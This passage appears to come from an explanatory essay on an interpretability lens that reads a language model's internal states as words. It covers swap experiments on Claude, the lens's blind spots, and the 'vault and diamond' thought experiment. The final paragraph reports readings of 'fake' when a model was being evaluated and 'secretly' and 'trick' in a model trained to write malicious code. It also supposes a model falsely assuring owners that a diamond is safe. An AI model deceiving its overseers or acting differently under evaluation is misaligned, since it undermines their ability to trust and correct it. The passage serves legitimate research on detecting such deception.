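They also replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap produced the right new answer to each. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

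The swaps show that a state can play the part in the model's reasoning that its English label suggests. The calculation of J does not guarantee this, because it uses only the state's average effect on the model's output. The J-lens finds an existing connection between the target's states and its words, whereas a LatentQA verbaliser gets its descriptions from another model.

Quine could accept much of this. A J-lens reading describes a disposition to speak, although the researcher finds it by calculation rather than by asking. The swaps also show how a state contributes to an answer, in addition to which words it makes more likely. But the researcher still has to assume what the model's words mean in order to interpret a reading, so the lens cannot settle what "rabbit" refers to.

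The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". Researchers swapped this for "French", which changed the model's answer when they asked what language the passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length without any numbers appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was. The lens reads only single tokens, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

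If the vault's predictor produces only video, it has no vocabulary for the lens to use. The same calculation would describe each state by its effect on the prediction of what the camera will show. To get answers in English, the trainers would have to train a reporter on human labels, and the reporter could again learn to report what people would believe.

The lens would be more useful if a language model ran the vault. Anthropic's researchers found "fake" and "fictional" in some readings when a model was being evaluated, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. If the lens showed "fake" while the model was assuring the owners that the diamond was safe, they would have good reason to open the vault. The absence of such words would be weaker evidence that the diamond was safe, because the model could be using the information without being ready to put it into words.
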